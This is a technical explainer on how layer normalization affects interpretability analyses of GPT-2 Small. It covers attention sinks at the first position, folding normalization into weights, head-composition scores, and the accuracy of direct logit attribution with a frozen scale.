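Normalization makes different first tokens look almost alike once an MLP has added the same large value to each. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (0, 3) and (0, −3). Scaled to a length of √2, they become (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41), which point in opposite directions. If an MLP first adds 100 to the first coordinate of each, the scaled vectors are (1.41, 0.04) and (1.41, −0.04), which are nearly identical. Every later head that reads the first position therefore gets nearly the same key in every prompt, and its queries can learn to match that key when no other token is more useful to attend to.

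Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out the corresponding circuit for GPT-2 Small. The circuit uses the second term of the attention score above, b xⱼᵀ / σⱼ, which is the same for every attending token. The first-layer MLP turns the embedding of position 1 into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates, and in nearly all layers these are the coordinates where b is largest. The first position therefore gets a high score from tokens throughout the text.

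They tested this on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The table shows the average attention weight from tokens in the second half to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 56.1% |
| Give the first position the second one's embedding | 1.7% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
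| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

So the sink in GPT-2 Small depends on the position embedding and hardly at all on the word. However, these interventions don't isolate σ, because replacing the first position's embedding changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

Other experiments suggest that a sink doesn't need a long vector. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization. In the ordinary pre-norm model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, was 46.0%. With an extra normalization on the output of each block, the largest activation fell to 520, but the sink ratio fell only to 44.7%. Baroni and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed layer normalization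 from GPT-2 Medium. The first vector's length stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the model, while the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look to training to explain why models learn such long vectors. Gradients travel backwards along the attention weights, so if hundreds of later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients accumulate there. In the models tested, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 positions. The derivative of normalization from the previous section contains the factor 1/σ, so a longer vector weakens these gradients before they reach the residual stream.

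If this explanation is right, weakening the gradients in some other way should make the long vectors unnecessary. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this by training models with a modified value path, and also with a change to only the backward pass. In both cases the sinks remained and the very large activations mostly disappeared. These results make it plausible that the size of σ at the first position has more to do with training than with anything the finished model computes. However, the experiments used Llama-style models, so they don't show that GPT-2's long first vector arose for the same reason.

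### Does the variance act as a condition on position?

Kamoda and colleagues argue that the scale takes part in the computation in the first layer of GPT-2. The operation itself allows this. Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm* showed in 2022 that small networks can solve classification problems with normalization as their only nonlinear step. For example, dividing a vector (t, 1) by its length turns t into t / √(t² + 1), an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large positive and negative values. A network can use such a curve to reduce a temperature to "hot" or "cold". These were toy networks, so the result doesn't establish whether a language model uses normalization in this way.

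The study by Kamoda and colleagues concerns detokenization, the process by which early layers join pieces of words into units, such as "Liber" and "tarian" into "Libertarian". They analysed GPT-2 Small's first attention layer from its weights alone, without running any text through the model. At this point each stream vector is just a token embedding e plus a position embedding p, so the attention score splits exactly into six terms:

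sᵢⱼ = (eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (beⱼᵀ + bpⱼᵀ) / σⱼ

The first term compares two tokens. In head 7, with "iens" as the current token, it gives the two highest scores in the vocabulary to " sap" and "Al", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". Apart from the scales, the terms pᵢWpⱼᵀ and bpⱼᵀ depend only on position, and they give higher scores to nearby tokens. Together, the three terms direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

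All six terms contain σⱼ. The covariance between token and position embeddings is tiny, so σⱼ² is close to the sum of their variances. Rarer words tend to have token embeddings with higher variance (the rank correlation between frequency and variance is −0.63), so layer normalization shrinks the position information more when the word is rare. The variance of the position embedding is nearly constant, except that it is exceptionally high at the first position and exceptionally low at the last, position 1,024. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that the last embedding is undertrained because GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token.

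The high variance at the first position also raises the first token's attention score. The token's position-related score is negative before the division by σⱼ, so a large σⱼ brings it closer to zero. Suppose the first token and an ordinary token both have a score of −20, with σⱼ = 5 for the first token and 1 for the other. The scores become −4 and −20. After the division by 8 they are −0.5 and −2.5, and the softmax gives the first token e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight. Kamoda and colleagues describe this as an if-then condition that raises the source token's score if it is the first in the text. They propose that the variance is so large because this lets the model use the first token as a sink.

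The condition doesn't always have a visible effect. In some heads, the scores of nearby tokens can exceed that of the first token as the text gets longer, and the softmax then gives the first token almost no weight.

σ almost certainly raises the first token's score in this layer, because the arithmetic follows directly from GPT-2's weights. The evidence for its purpose is weaker, since Kamoda and colleagues did not measure what the model loses when σ is held constant. Heimersheim removed the separate constant for the first position near the end of his fine-tuning, and the finished model performed nearly as well as the original. GPT-2 Small can therefore do without separate scaling at the first position after some further training, although the original model may still use it.

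## What does folding layer normalization into the weights change?

Besides dividing by σ, layer normalization centres each vector and applies a gain and a shift. These other steps are the same for every vector, and in GPT-2 a matrix multiplication always follows them, so an analyst can merge, or fold, them into the neighbouring weights. The folded model makes the same predictions as the original, but its weight matrices hold different numbers, and some methods for interpreting heads use only those numbers.

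### The derivation

Write z for the stream vector x after centring and division by its scale, so that LN(x) = γ ⊙ z + β. A component reads this vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix W, which has one row for each of the 768 coordinates, and adding a bias b. Multiplying out gives

(γ ⊙ z + β) W + b = z (DW) + (βW + b)

where D is the diagonal matrix with the entries of γ on its diagonal. DW is W with each row multiplied by the gain of its coordinate. The shift passes through the original matrix W and becomes a constant, which the analyst adds to the bias.

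Suppose two coordinates have gains of (2, 0.5) and shifts of (1, 0), and the corresponding entries in one column of W are (1, 4). The folded weights are (2 · 1, 0.5 · 4) = (2, 2), and the added bias is 1 · 1 + 0 · 4 = 1. Before folding, the second input looks four times as important as the first. After folding, their weights are equal because they include the gains, which double the first coordinate and halve the second.

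That leaves centring. The entries of z add up to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of a column of DW doesn't change the column's dot product with z. The analyst can therefore subtract each column's own mean from it. The resulting matrix W′ ignores the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and gives the same answer for x as for the centred x:

LN(x) W + b = x W′ / σ(x) + b′, where b′ = βW + b

The four-dimensional stream (8, 2, 0, −6) from the first section, with its scale of 5, provides a check. Suppose the gain is (2, 0.5, 1, 1), the shift is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the column is (1, 4, 0, 0). In the original model, layer normalization turns the stream into (3.8, 0.1, −0.2, −1.4), and the column gives 3.8 + 4 · 0.1 = 4.2. In the folded model, multiplying the column by the gain gives (2, 2, 0, 0), and subtracting the mean gives (1, 1, −1, −1). Applying this column to the raw stream, dividing by the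 scale and adding the shift's contribution of 1 gives (8 + 2 − 0 + 6) / 5 + 1 = 4.2. The last two weights change from 0 to −1 because those coordinates affect the mean that centring subtracts.

Only the division by σ(x) remains, and the model still has to calculate it from the centred vector at every position.

### Folding each part of GPT-2 Small

In each block of GPT-2 Small, the first normalization feeds into the query, key and value matrices of all 12 heads. Folding therefore multiplies the rows of 36 matrices by its gain and uses its shift to add a constant to each of their biases. The second normalization folds into the MLP's input matrix, which has a column for each of 3,072 neurons, and the model's final normalization folds into the unembedding. Folding merges all 38,400 learned numbers from the model's 25 normalizations into these weights and biases.

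The shift can influence attention weights only through the query bias, because the folded key bias adds the same number to every source token's attention score. Kamoda and colleagues folded GPT-2's weights before deriving the attention score formula in the previous section, so the formula has no separate gain or shift. Its query bias already includes the shift's contribution.

GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, so folding the final normalization's shift into it creates one, with 50,257 constant entries that the model adds to the logits whatever the text. *Traveling Words* (2023) ranked GPT-2 Small's tokens by adding each token's bias to the length of its vector after scaling by the final gain. The comma, "the", "and", "a" and "in" ranked highest, and uncommon bytes ranked lowest. This suggests a built-in preference for common tokens, although the ranking combines a length with a bias and so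 doesn't isolate the effect of the shift.

GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The final layer normalization's gain applies only to unembedding, so a folded model needs two separate matrices.

### Three related steps

TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for inspecting language models, long folded layer normalization into the weights and made three other changes whenever a user loaded a model. *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents all four as defaults.

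**Centring the writing weights** removes the average from everything a component adds to the stream. It applies to the token and position embeddings and to the output weights and biases of attention and MLPs. Everything that reads the stream in GPT-2 subtracts the average anyway, so no component's input changes. But the measured lengths of writes change slightly, such as from 2 to 1.73 for source B in the toy example.

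**Folding the value biases** settles how to credit the constant bᵥWₒ that each head writes whatever its attention pattern. The library sets bᵥ to zero and moves the constants of all 12 heads into the layer's output bias:

bₒ′ = bₒ + Σₕ bᵥʰ Wₒʰ

Moving the value bias into the attention layer's output bias has to come after folding layer normalization, because folding adds the shift's contribution βWᵥ to the value bias. The move leaves the layer's total output the same but removes the constant part of each head's write. For example, if a head writes (0.8, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0) of that is constant, its write becomes (0.8, 1.5, 0, 0).

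The choice can affect ablation. Replacing the head's output with zero removes the constant from the original model but not from the processed one. Replacing the output with an average, or with the head's output on another text, has the same effect in both models, because in the original model both the head's output and its replacement contain the constant.

**Centring the unembedding** subtracts the average token direction from each token's direction. It is the only step that changes the logits, but it shifts all 50,257 at a given position by the same amount, so logit differences and softmax probabilities stay the same.

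Centring the unembedding can greatly change how an analyst describes a single logit. In an earlier example, tokens A and B had the unembedding directions (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the token's own part of the stream, (8.5, 0), supplied more than 90% of A's score. If these two tokens were the whole vocabulary, the average direction would be (3, 0), and centring would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1). The token's own part would then contribute nothing to either logit. The context part, (0, 2), would contribute 2 and −2, so the difference between the logits would still be 4. Centring can therefore change a part's percentage of a single logit, but not its contribution to a logit difference.

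| Step | Logits | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Folding gain, shift and centring | Same | Reading weights and their biases |
| Centring the writing weights | Same | Lengths of writes and of the stream |
| Folding the value biases | Same | Each head's own write |
| Centring the unembedding | All shifted equally at each position | Contributions to single logits |

These steps don't change any attention weights. Folding the gain and shift also doesn't change what a head writes to the residual stream, because the head does the same calculation with its factors grouped differently. The steps matter most for methods that examine the model's weights without running it on any text.

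### Reading a head from its weights

Analysts often summarize a head by two matrices, one for what it moves and one for where it attends. With centring left out, folding changes them as follows:

| | Original | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Value-output | WᵥWₒ | D WᵥWₒ |
| Query-key | W_Q W_Kᵀ | D W_Q W_Kᵀ D |

The gain scales only one side of the value-output matrix but both sides of the query-key matrix, because the attending token and the source token pass through the same normalization. If a coordinate has a gain of 0.5, the query-key weight between that coordinate in one token and the same coordinate in the other shrinks to a quarter of its original value.

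The main argument for folding is that the split between gain and weights is arbitrary. Ignoring the shift, a gain of (4, 0.25) with weights of (0.5, 8) gives the same model as a gain of (2, 0.5) with weights of (1, 4), provided all 36 matrices that share the gain are rescaled in the same way. Folding yields (2, 2) in both cases. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives removing this arbitrariness as a reason to process weights before comparing them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applies the same steps before comparing neurons.

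Folded weights show how strongly a component responds to equal changes in the coordinates of z, but they still don't measure influence, because these coordinates vary by different amounts in real text. With folded weights of (2, 2), a coordinate that typically varies by 0.1 changes the result by 0.2, and one that typically varies by 1 changes it by 2.

The singular vectors of a head's matrices also depend on folding. These are perpendicular directions, each paired with a singular value, and analysts use those with the largest values to describe what a head does. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4 has singular values 4 and 1, and its main direction is the second coordinate. Folding in a gain of (2, 0.5) makes both singular values 2, so no direction stands out. A gain of (2, 0.25) would make them 2 and 1, and the main direction would become the first coordinate.

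*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) studies GPT-2 heads, especially 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. It multiplies singular vectors of a head's value-output matrix by the unembedding to see which tokens they favour. Folding in the gain before the head can change the singular vectors, and folding in the final gain can change the list of tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) compares the singular vectors of query-key matrices with the directions of known features. On GPT-2, such a comparison needs both in the same coordinates, either before or after the gain.

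Weight-based scores also omit σ, because it exists only when the model processes a text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calculates connections between components from folded and centred weights, so it relies on rankings of connections into a single reader, which σ can't change.

### Two scores for connections between heads

How much folding matters in practice depends on the score. Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score in 2021 to estimate from the weights whether a later head uses what an earlier head writes. If A is the earlier head's value-output matrix and B is the matrix with which the later head reads, the score is

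‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose A passes on only the first coordinate, and B has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The score is 1 / √17 = 0.24. After folding with a gain of (2, 0.5), B has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and the score is 2 / √8 = 0.71, although the model computes the same thing as before.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared this score with one that ignores how strongly a matrix stretches each direction. A head in GPT-2 Small writes into a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from one. The projection kernel measures the overlap of two such subspaces:

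cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The θs are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and each later one is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those already chosen. The result is 64 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and about 5.3 on average for random ones.

They calculated both scores for GPT-2 Small before and after folding the normalizations and centring the writing weights. For each kind of connection, they listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads and counted how many pairs appeared in both lists.

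| Connection | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Output to key | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Output to value | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total | 16 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

Just switching to folded weights would thus replace nearly three quarters of the connections in a wiring diagram drawn from the composition score. The new diagram also showed many pairs of heads connected through both queries and keys, and long-range query and key connections that were absent from the original.

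The correlations between old and new scores are consistent with this. Across all 10,296 pairs of heads and 16 combinations of weight types, the projection kernel's average correlation was 0.989. The composition score's correlation was as low as 0.546 for the combination of key and output weights.

Folding changed scores that involved only query and key weights more than scores that involved only value and output weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't explain this difference. For the composition score, one possible reason is that the gain enters the query-key matrix on both sides. This can't be the whole explanation, because the projection kernel uses each weight matrix on its own and still shows the same pattern, though more weakly.

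The kernel was found to be stable in GPT-2 Small, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this. For a reader with a single column, folding can change the column's direction from (1, 4) to (2, 2), which reduces its angle to the first coordinate axis from 76° to 45°. Its overlap with a head that writes only to the first coordinate then rises from 0.06 to 0.5.

Stability also doesn't show that the kernel finds the right connections. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether it does, using 36 heads with known roles, most of them from the name task. They ranked pairs of heads by each score and measured how well the ranking picked out the known heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. But for output-to-value connections, the kernel scored 0.289, and a different similarity measure did best with 0.428. These results come from the original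 weights, so they don't establish how well the composition score would do on folded ones.

Many pairs of matrices Wᵥ and Wₒ have the same product, and TransformerLens also has an optional step, off by default, that selects one such pair. The version described in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* puts all the stretching into Wᵥ, so a head's internal 64-number vector has the same norm as the vector the head writes to the residual stream. This changes the separate matrices but not their product, so unlike folding, it doesn't affect the composition score.

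### When not to fold

Folding causes errors if another tool applies the gain again. The tuned lens, a method for turning the stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction, applies the model's final layer normalization itself. A tutorial for the Tuned Lens package therefore loads GPT-2 Small with folding switched off. Applying the gain of (2, 0.5) and shift of (1, 0) to the already folded weights (2, 2) would produce effective weights of (4, 1) instead of (2, 2), and an added bias of 3 instead of 1.

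The opposite error is to use unfolded weights in a calculation that assumes they are folded. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that direct logit attribution on the original weights gives wrong results. Those weights can give correct results, but only if the analyst explicitly applies the centring and the final gain.

Folding alone preserves the logits apart from rounding, so any larger mismatch with the original model must come from centring the unembedding. The same guide nevertheless gives folding as the reason to avoid processing when a user wants to match the original logits. Rounding can matter in mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike GPT-2 Small, send each token through a few selected subnetworks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains that a tiny error can change which subnetworks are selected, producing a much larger error. It recommends skipping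 the processing or using higher precision.

Some architectures need a different procedure. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean or adding a bias. The gain can be folded in as before, but the centring steps would change the predictions because the components of these models use the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In a post-norm model such as BERT, the normalized vector also continues along the residual connection. Folding the gain only into the next attention layer's weights doesn't work there because it would remove the gain from the residual path.

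### The change of defaults in 2026

For years, TransformerLens processed GPT-2 Small's weights by default when loading the model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced on April 17 that the library's new loading system keeps the original weights. Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. This overwrites the weights, so they have to reload the model to get the originals back.

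The old loader still worked in version 3, so for some months the same library could return either form. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September 2026. Code that only generates text or plots attention maps should give the same results with either form, apart from rounding. Composition scores, singular vectors, write lengths and contributions to single logits can all differ, so anyone reproducing such a result needs to know which library version, loader and processing options the original analysis used.

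## How accurate is direct logit attribution with a frozen scale?

Direct logit attribution measures how much one component's write adds to the logit of a chosen output token. After folding, the division by σ is the only remaining obstacle. Analysts usually handle it by freezing the scale, which means running the model, recording the σ of the final layer normalization, and dividing every write by it. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the logit, but they are much less accurate as estimates of how the logit would change if a write were missing. Baroni and colleagues found that, across the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the contribution differs from the actual change by about half the size of that change on average.

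### From writes to logits

Take a prompt and the position at which GPT-2 Small predicts the next token. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model once and store everything it adds to the stream at that position: 2 embeddings, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and 12 attention biases. Store the final scale σ as well.
2. Centre each of these 170 vectors.
3. Divide each vector by the stored σ.
4. Choose an output direction w. For a single logit, this is the token's unembedding direction, multiplied entry by entry by the gain of the final normalization. For a logit difference, it is the correct token's direction minus the wrong token's.
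5. Take the dot product of each vector with w.

For a centred write c, the score is

attribution(c) = c · w / σ

The 170 centred vectors add up to the centred final stream r, so their scores add up to r · w / σ. The model's logit is this sum plus a constant that comes from the shift of the final normalization. With that constant included, the sum is exact apart from rounding. Freezing σ causes no error in the sum, because σ is the number the model divided by. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method, more cautiously calls the fixed scale an approximation and describes the sum as approximately equal to the logit.

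The four-dimensional example from the first section shows this. Its stream, (8, 2, 0, −6), becomes (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) after normalization. With an output direction of (0, 5, 0, 0), the logit is 5 · 0.2 = 1. The token's own vector contributes −0.3, source A −0.2 and source B 1.5, which also add up to 1. The token's vector and source A's vector are both zero in the second coordinate, so their scores are negative only because of centring.

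Source B thus supplies 150% of the logit. Percentages are hard to interpret when contributions have different signs. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split logits into the contributions of single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net total, and twenty times as large in a model that Oskin trained with GPT-2 Small's architecture. At that ratio, a net total of 10 would consist of 210 in positive contributions and −200 in negative ones. A component that contributes 10 would then account for 100% of the net total but only 2.4% of the sum of absolute values, which is 410.

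The number of components that appear to matter depends heavily on the denominator. In Oskin's model, 53 components supplied 90% of the net total for a prediction. But when contributions were measured against the sum of their absolute values, a prediction in the models studied seemed to depend on at least three thousand components. Whole heads and MLPs cancel each other less than their individual channels and neurons do, but the same ambiguity applies to them.

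The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) follows the five steps but leaves out the gain, so it needs weights with the gain folded in. It can also normalize each vector by its own scale instead of the stored one. That option is for the logit lens, which converts the whole stream at an intermediate layer into logits to show what the model would predict at that point. The logit lens uses a different σ at each layer, so the change in its logits from one layer to the next generally differs from the attribution of what the layer added to the stream.

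The procedure also works for individual source tokens, because a head's write is a sum over them. The contribution of source token j through one head is

αᵢⱼ f(uⱼ) · w / σ

after centring. Like the context-mixing ratio, this score credits each token with everything in the stream at that token's position.

### How researchers have used the scores

In their study of the name task, Wang and colleagues found the name-mover heads mainly by replacing head outputs. To check what those heads write, they took the dot product of a head's output with a name's unembedding direction and compared it with how strongly the head attended to that name. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81, so the heads raised a name's logit more when they attended to it more.

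Wang and colleagues did not divide these dot products by the final scale, σ. They report in a footnote that approximating the normalization was complicated and gave similar correlations. Leaving out σ can't change the order of heads on a single prompt, and it probably matters little across prompts, since σ is similar at ordinary positions.

Attribution played a larger part in the study of head 10.7, one of the heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is the head's main role on text in general. If earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to it and lowers its logit. For example, earlier layers tend to complete "All's fair in love and" with "love", and head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

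They first calculated from the weights what the head would output if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They then checked this on web text, taking all pairs of tokens for which the head's attention weight was above 10% and applying direct logit attribution to the part of the head's output that came from the source token. The source was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of cases. When it was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was a close relative 90% of the time, such as the singular of a plural or the same word with a space in front.

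These results depend only on how the tokens rank at one position, so the final scale can't affect them. The gain can affect them, but McDougall and colleagues had folded it into the weights.

They measured the head's effect on the model's uncertainty by subtraction instead, comparing the entropy of the predicted probabilities with and without the head's output. Entropy is high when the model spreads its prediction over many tokens. Head 10.7 raised the entropy, while most other heads lowered it. Attribution can't measure this effect, because entropy isn't a linear function of the stream and doesn't split into one term per component.

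### The error against deletion

The deletion effect is what happens to the logit when the analyst subtracts c from the final stream and lets layer normalization calculate a new scale, σ′:

deletion(c) = r · w / σ − (r − c) · w / σ′

Subtracting this from the attribution gives

c · w / σ − r · w / σ + (r − c) · w / σ′ = ((r − c) · w) (1/σ′ − 1/σ)

The first factor is what remains in the stream after the deletion, measured along the output direction. The second is the change in the multiplier that normalization applies to it. The two scores agree if deleting the write leaves the scale unchanged. If the scale falls, the rest of the stream affects the logit more than before, which offsets some of the loss.

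Suppose that c · w is 5 and that deleting the write lowers the scale from 10 to 9.8. A head would cause this drop if its write were a fifth as long as the final stream and perpendicular to everything else in it. The result depends on r · w, which tends to be larger for a single logit than for a logit difference:

| | Single logit | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| r · w | 150 | 30 |
| Before deletion, r · w / 10 | 15.00 | 3.00 |
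| After deletion, (r − c) · w / 9.8 | 14.80 | 2.55 |
| Deletion effect | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Attribution, 5 / 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attribution minus deletion effect | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In the first column, the attribution is about two and a half times the deletion effect, although the scale changed by only 2%. That change applies to a remaining logit of almost 15, so it shifts the logit by about 0.3, compared with the head's own contribution of 0.5.

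Let L stand for r · w / σ, A for the attribution and p for the proportion by which the scale falls. The deletion effect is then

(A − pL) / (1 − p)

When L is positive, deleting the write lowers the logit only if the head's share of the logit, A / L, is greater than p. In the first column, the share is 3.3% and p is 2%. If the scale fell to 9.6 instead, p would be 4% and the deletion effect would be −0.10, so deleting a write that supports the token would raise its logit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such reversals, in which setting a head's output to zero can increase the logit difference even though the head's direct effect is positive.

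The attribution can also be too low. A write that points against the rest of the stream shortens it, so deleting the write raises the scale. With σ′ = 10.2 in the first column, the deletion effect is 0.78, but the attribution is only 0.50.

### Do the two scores rank heads in the same order?

According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), the final rescaling is roughly the same for all heads at a given step and doesn't change their ranking. This is true when every head's contribution is divided by the stored σ. But deletion produces a different σ′ for each head, so it can change the order. Suppose a second head has c · w = 4 and deleting it leaves the scale at 10. It scores 0.40 by both methods, which is below the first head's 0.50 by attribution but above its 0.20 by deletion.

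Some evidence suggests that the overall pattern of scores holds in practice. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts that call for a later year than the one given. It first scored components by projecting their outputs onto token directions without the final normalization. It then replaced each component's direct input to the logits and measured how the model's real logits changed. For the neurons it examined, the two methods' results differed only in magnitude, and it reports that its findings for whole MLPs and heads also held.

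That is a weaker test than deletion. A single neuron usually writes too little to change the scale much, and a component's output on another text probably has a similar length to the original, so σ′ stays close to σ in both cases. The study still suggests that ignoring normalization is unlikely to hide which components matter most in a narrow task, even if the sizes of the effects are wrong.

### Why logit differences should suffer less

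The error is proportional to (r − c) · w, so it is small when the rest of the stream contributes little along the chosen direction. A single logit often includes a large term shared by all tokens. This term stays in the stream after a head is removed and is multiplied by the new scale, but it cancels in the difference between two logits.

In the extreme case, two tokens are tied and r · w is 0. The attribution in the example is still 0.50 and the deletion effect is 0.51, so the error is only 2%, the same as the change in the scale. In the name task, the average logit difference is 3.56. If a head contributes 1 to this difference and deleting it lowers the scale by 2%, the error would be 0.05.

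This advantage follows from the algebra, but Baroni and colleagues did not measure it because they tested only single logits. It also does not hold for every pair of tokens. If the model gives the correct token a much higher logit than an absurd alternative, the logit difference and its error can both be as large as they are for a single logit. The TransformerLens documentation warns that choosing the correct and incorrect tokens is "both important and difficult", and recommends also looking at a component's effect on all tokens.

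Centring the unembedding helps for the same reason. Suppose that 120 of the 150 in the first column is common to every token in the vocabulary, and that none of the head's 5 is. Centring then reduces r · w to 30, which gives the numbers in the second column. The deletion effect rises from 0.20 to 0.45, although the model, the prompt and the predicted probabilities are the same. The percentage error for a single logit therefore depends partly on how the analyst defines the zero point of the logits.

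### The measured error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues calculated both scores for every attention head, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of texts. They had removed sequences containing tokens that don't occur in the web text they used for fine-tuning. At each position, they scored the logit of the token that actually came next. Their error measure is

average of |attribution − deletion effect| / average of |deletion effect|

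One study compared the original GPT-2 Small with a version whose layer normalizations no longer divide by a changing scale. Making that version took 300 steps of fine-tuning, so the study also fine-tuned an ordinary copy for the same number of steps as a control.

| Model | Average error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned, with normalization | 58% | 39–75% |
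| Fine-tuned, without normalization | 0% | 0% |

The third result follows from the formula, because if σ is a constant, 1/σ′ − 1/σ is zero for every write and attribution equals deletion. The measurement confirms that the experimenters calculated both scores consistently, and the control confirms that fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the error. The intervals for the first two models overlap too much to show that fine-tuning made attribution worse.

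A small change in the scale can produce an error of 49%. In the single-logit example, a fall from 10 to 9.89 would produce an error of 48%. The interval is wide for a test with about half a million token positions, which suggests that the error differs a lot from head to head.

The figure is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't give the typical error of a single score. If the deletion effects of two heads are 0.2 and 0.6 and the errors are 0.3 and 0.1, the average error is 0.2 and the average effect is 0.4, which gives 50%, but the individual errors are 150% and 17%. Baroni and colleagues chose averages because they saw no consistent proportional relationship between error and effect across samples. This follows from the formula, in which the error depends mostly on the rest of the stream and the change in scale, not on how far the head writes towards the token. An analyst therefore can't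 correct attribution scores by multiplying them all by the same number.

The experiment also doesn't show how often the two scores rank heads differently or how large the error is for logit differences. The percentage would probably be different for centred logits, and the published formulas don't include centring.

A revised version of the paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. Its abstract repeats that attribution gives the exact direct effect in the models without normalization, and the conference slides mention a test on 1,000 examples. Neither gives new percentages, so the 2025 figures remain the best available.

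### Dividing up a logit or deleting a write

Baroni and colleagues treat the deletion effect as the true value and attribution as an approximation to it. This is right by definition when the goal is to predict what an intervention on the final stream would do. But attribution can also be used for a different purpose, to show how the logit the model actually produced divides among the components.

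A head can have a nonzero attribution even when deleting it would not change the logit. Suppose ten heads all write the same vector, c, and nothing else is in the stream, so r = 10c. If r · w = 150 and σ = 10, the logit is 15 and each head's attribution is 1.5. Deleting one head reduces both r · w and σ by 10%, so the logit is still 135 / 9 = 15. Each head therefore has a deletion effect of zero, although together the heads produce the entire logit.

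Neither score is wrong here. Any nine of the heads are enough, so the deletion test correctly shows that no single head is necessary. This doesn't mean that the heads had no part in the prediction. Their attribution scores do reflect that part, but using them to predict the effect of removing one head would give an error of 1.5.

Deletion effects also don't add up to the logit. In the four-dimensional example, they are −6.94 for the token's own vector, −0.27 for source A and 1.50 for source B, which total −5.71, whereas the logit is 1. B's deletion effect is almost identical to its frozen-scale score because deleting B lowers the scale only from 5 to 4.97. Deleting the token's own vector lowers the scale to 0.82 and makes everything else about six times as large, so its deletion effect is −6.94 while its frozen-scale score is −0.3.

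*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues for freezing the scale in a related method. When one component's output shrinks, normalization enlarges the contributions of all the others. Ordinary gradients include this compensation and so underestimate the component's importance, which is why the method holds σ constant when calculating them. This is a good reason to freeze the scale when measuring what a component itself supplied, but it makes predictions of the model's behaviour worse because the compensation does occur in the model.

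Deletion also replaces the write with a zero vector, which is an arbitrary choice. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output. They found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced outputs with their averages. For a replacement in the final stream, the error formula still holds if c is the difference between the write and its average. If much of the write is the same in every prompt, this difference is shorter than the whole write and will usually change the scale less.

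### Effects through later layers

Both scores keep the outputs of all later components as they were in the original run, so they measure a direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) contrasts this with the total effect, measured by changing a component's output and letting the change pass through the rest of the model. The two effects can differ greatly, as with the S-inhibition heads in the name task, which influence the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

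*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* lists three sources of error in direct scores for early heads, from least to most severe: the final rescaling, later attention heads and later MLPs. Later heads can amplify or cancel an early head's output. A later MLP can turn output that doesn't point towards the answer into output that does, and a direct score misses this entirely.

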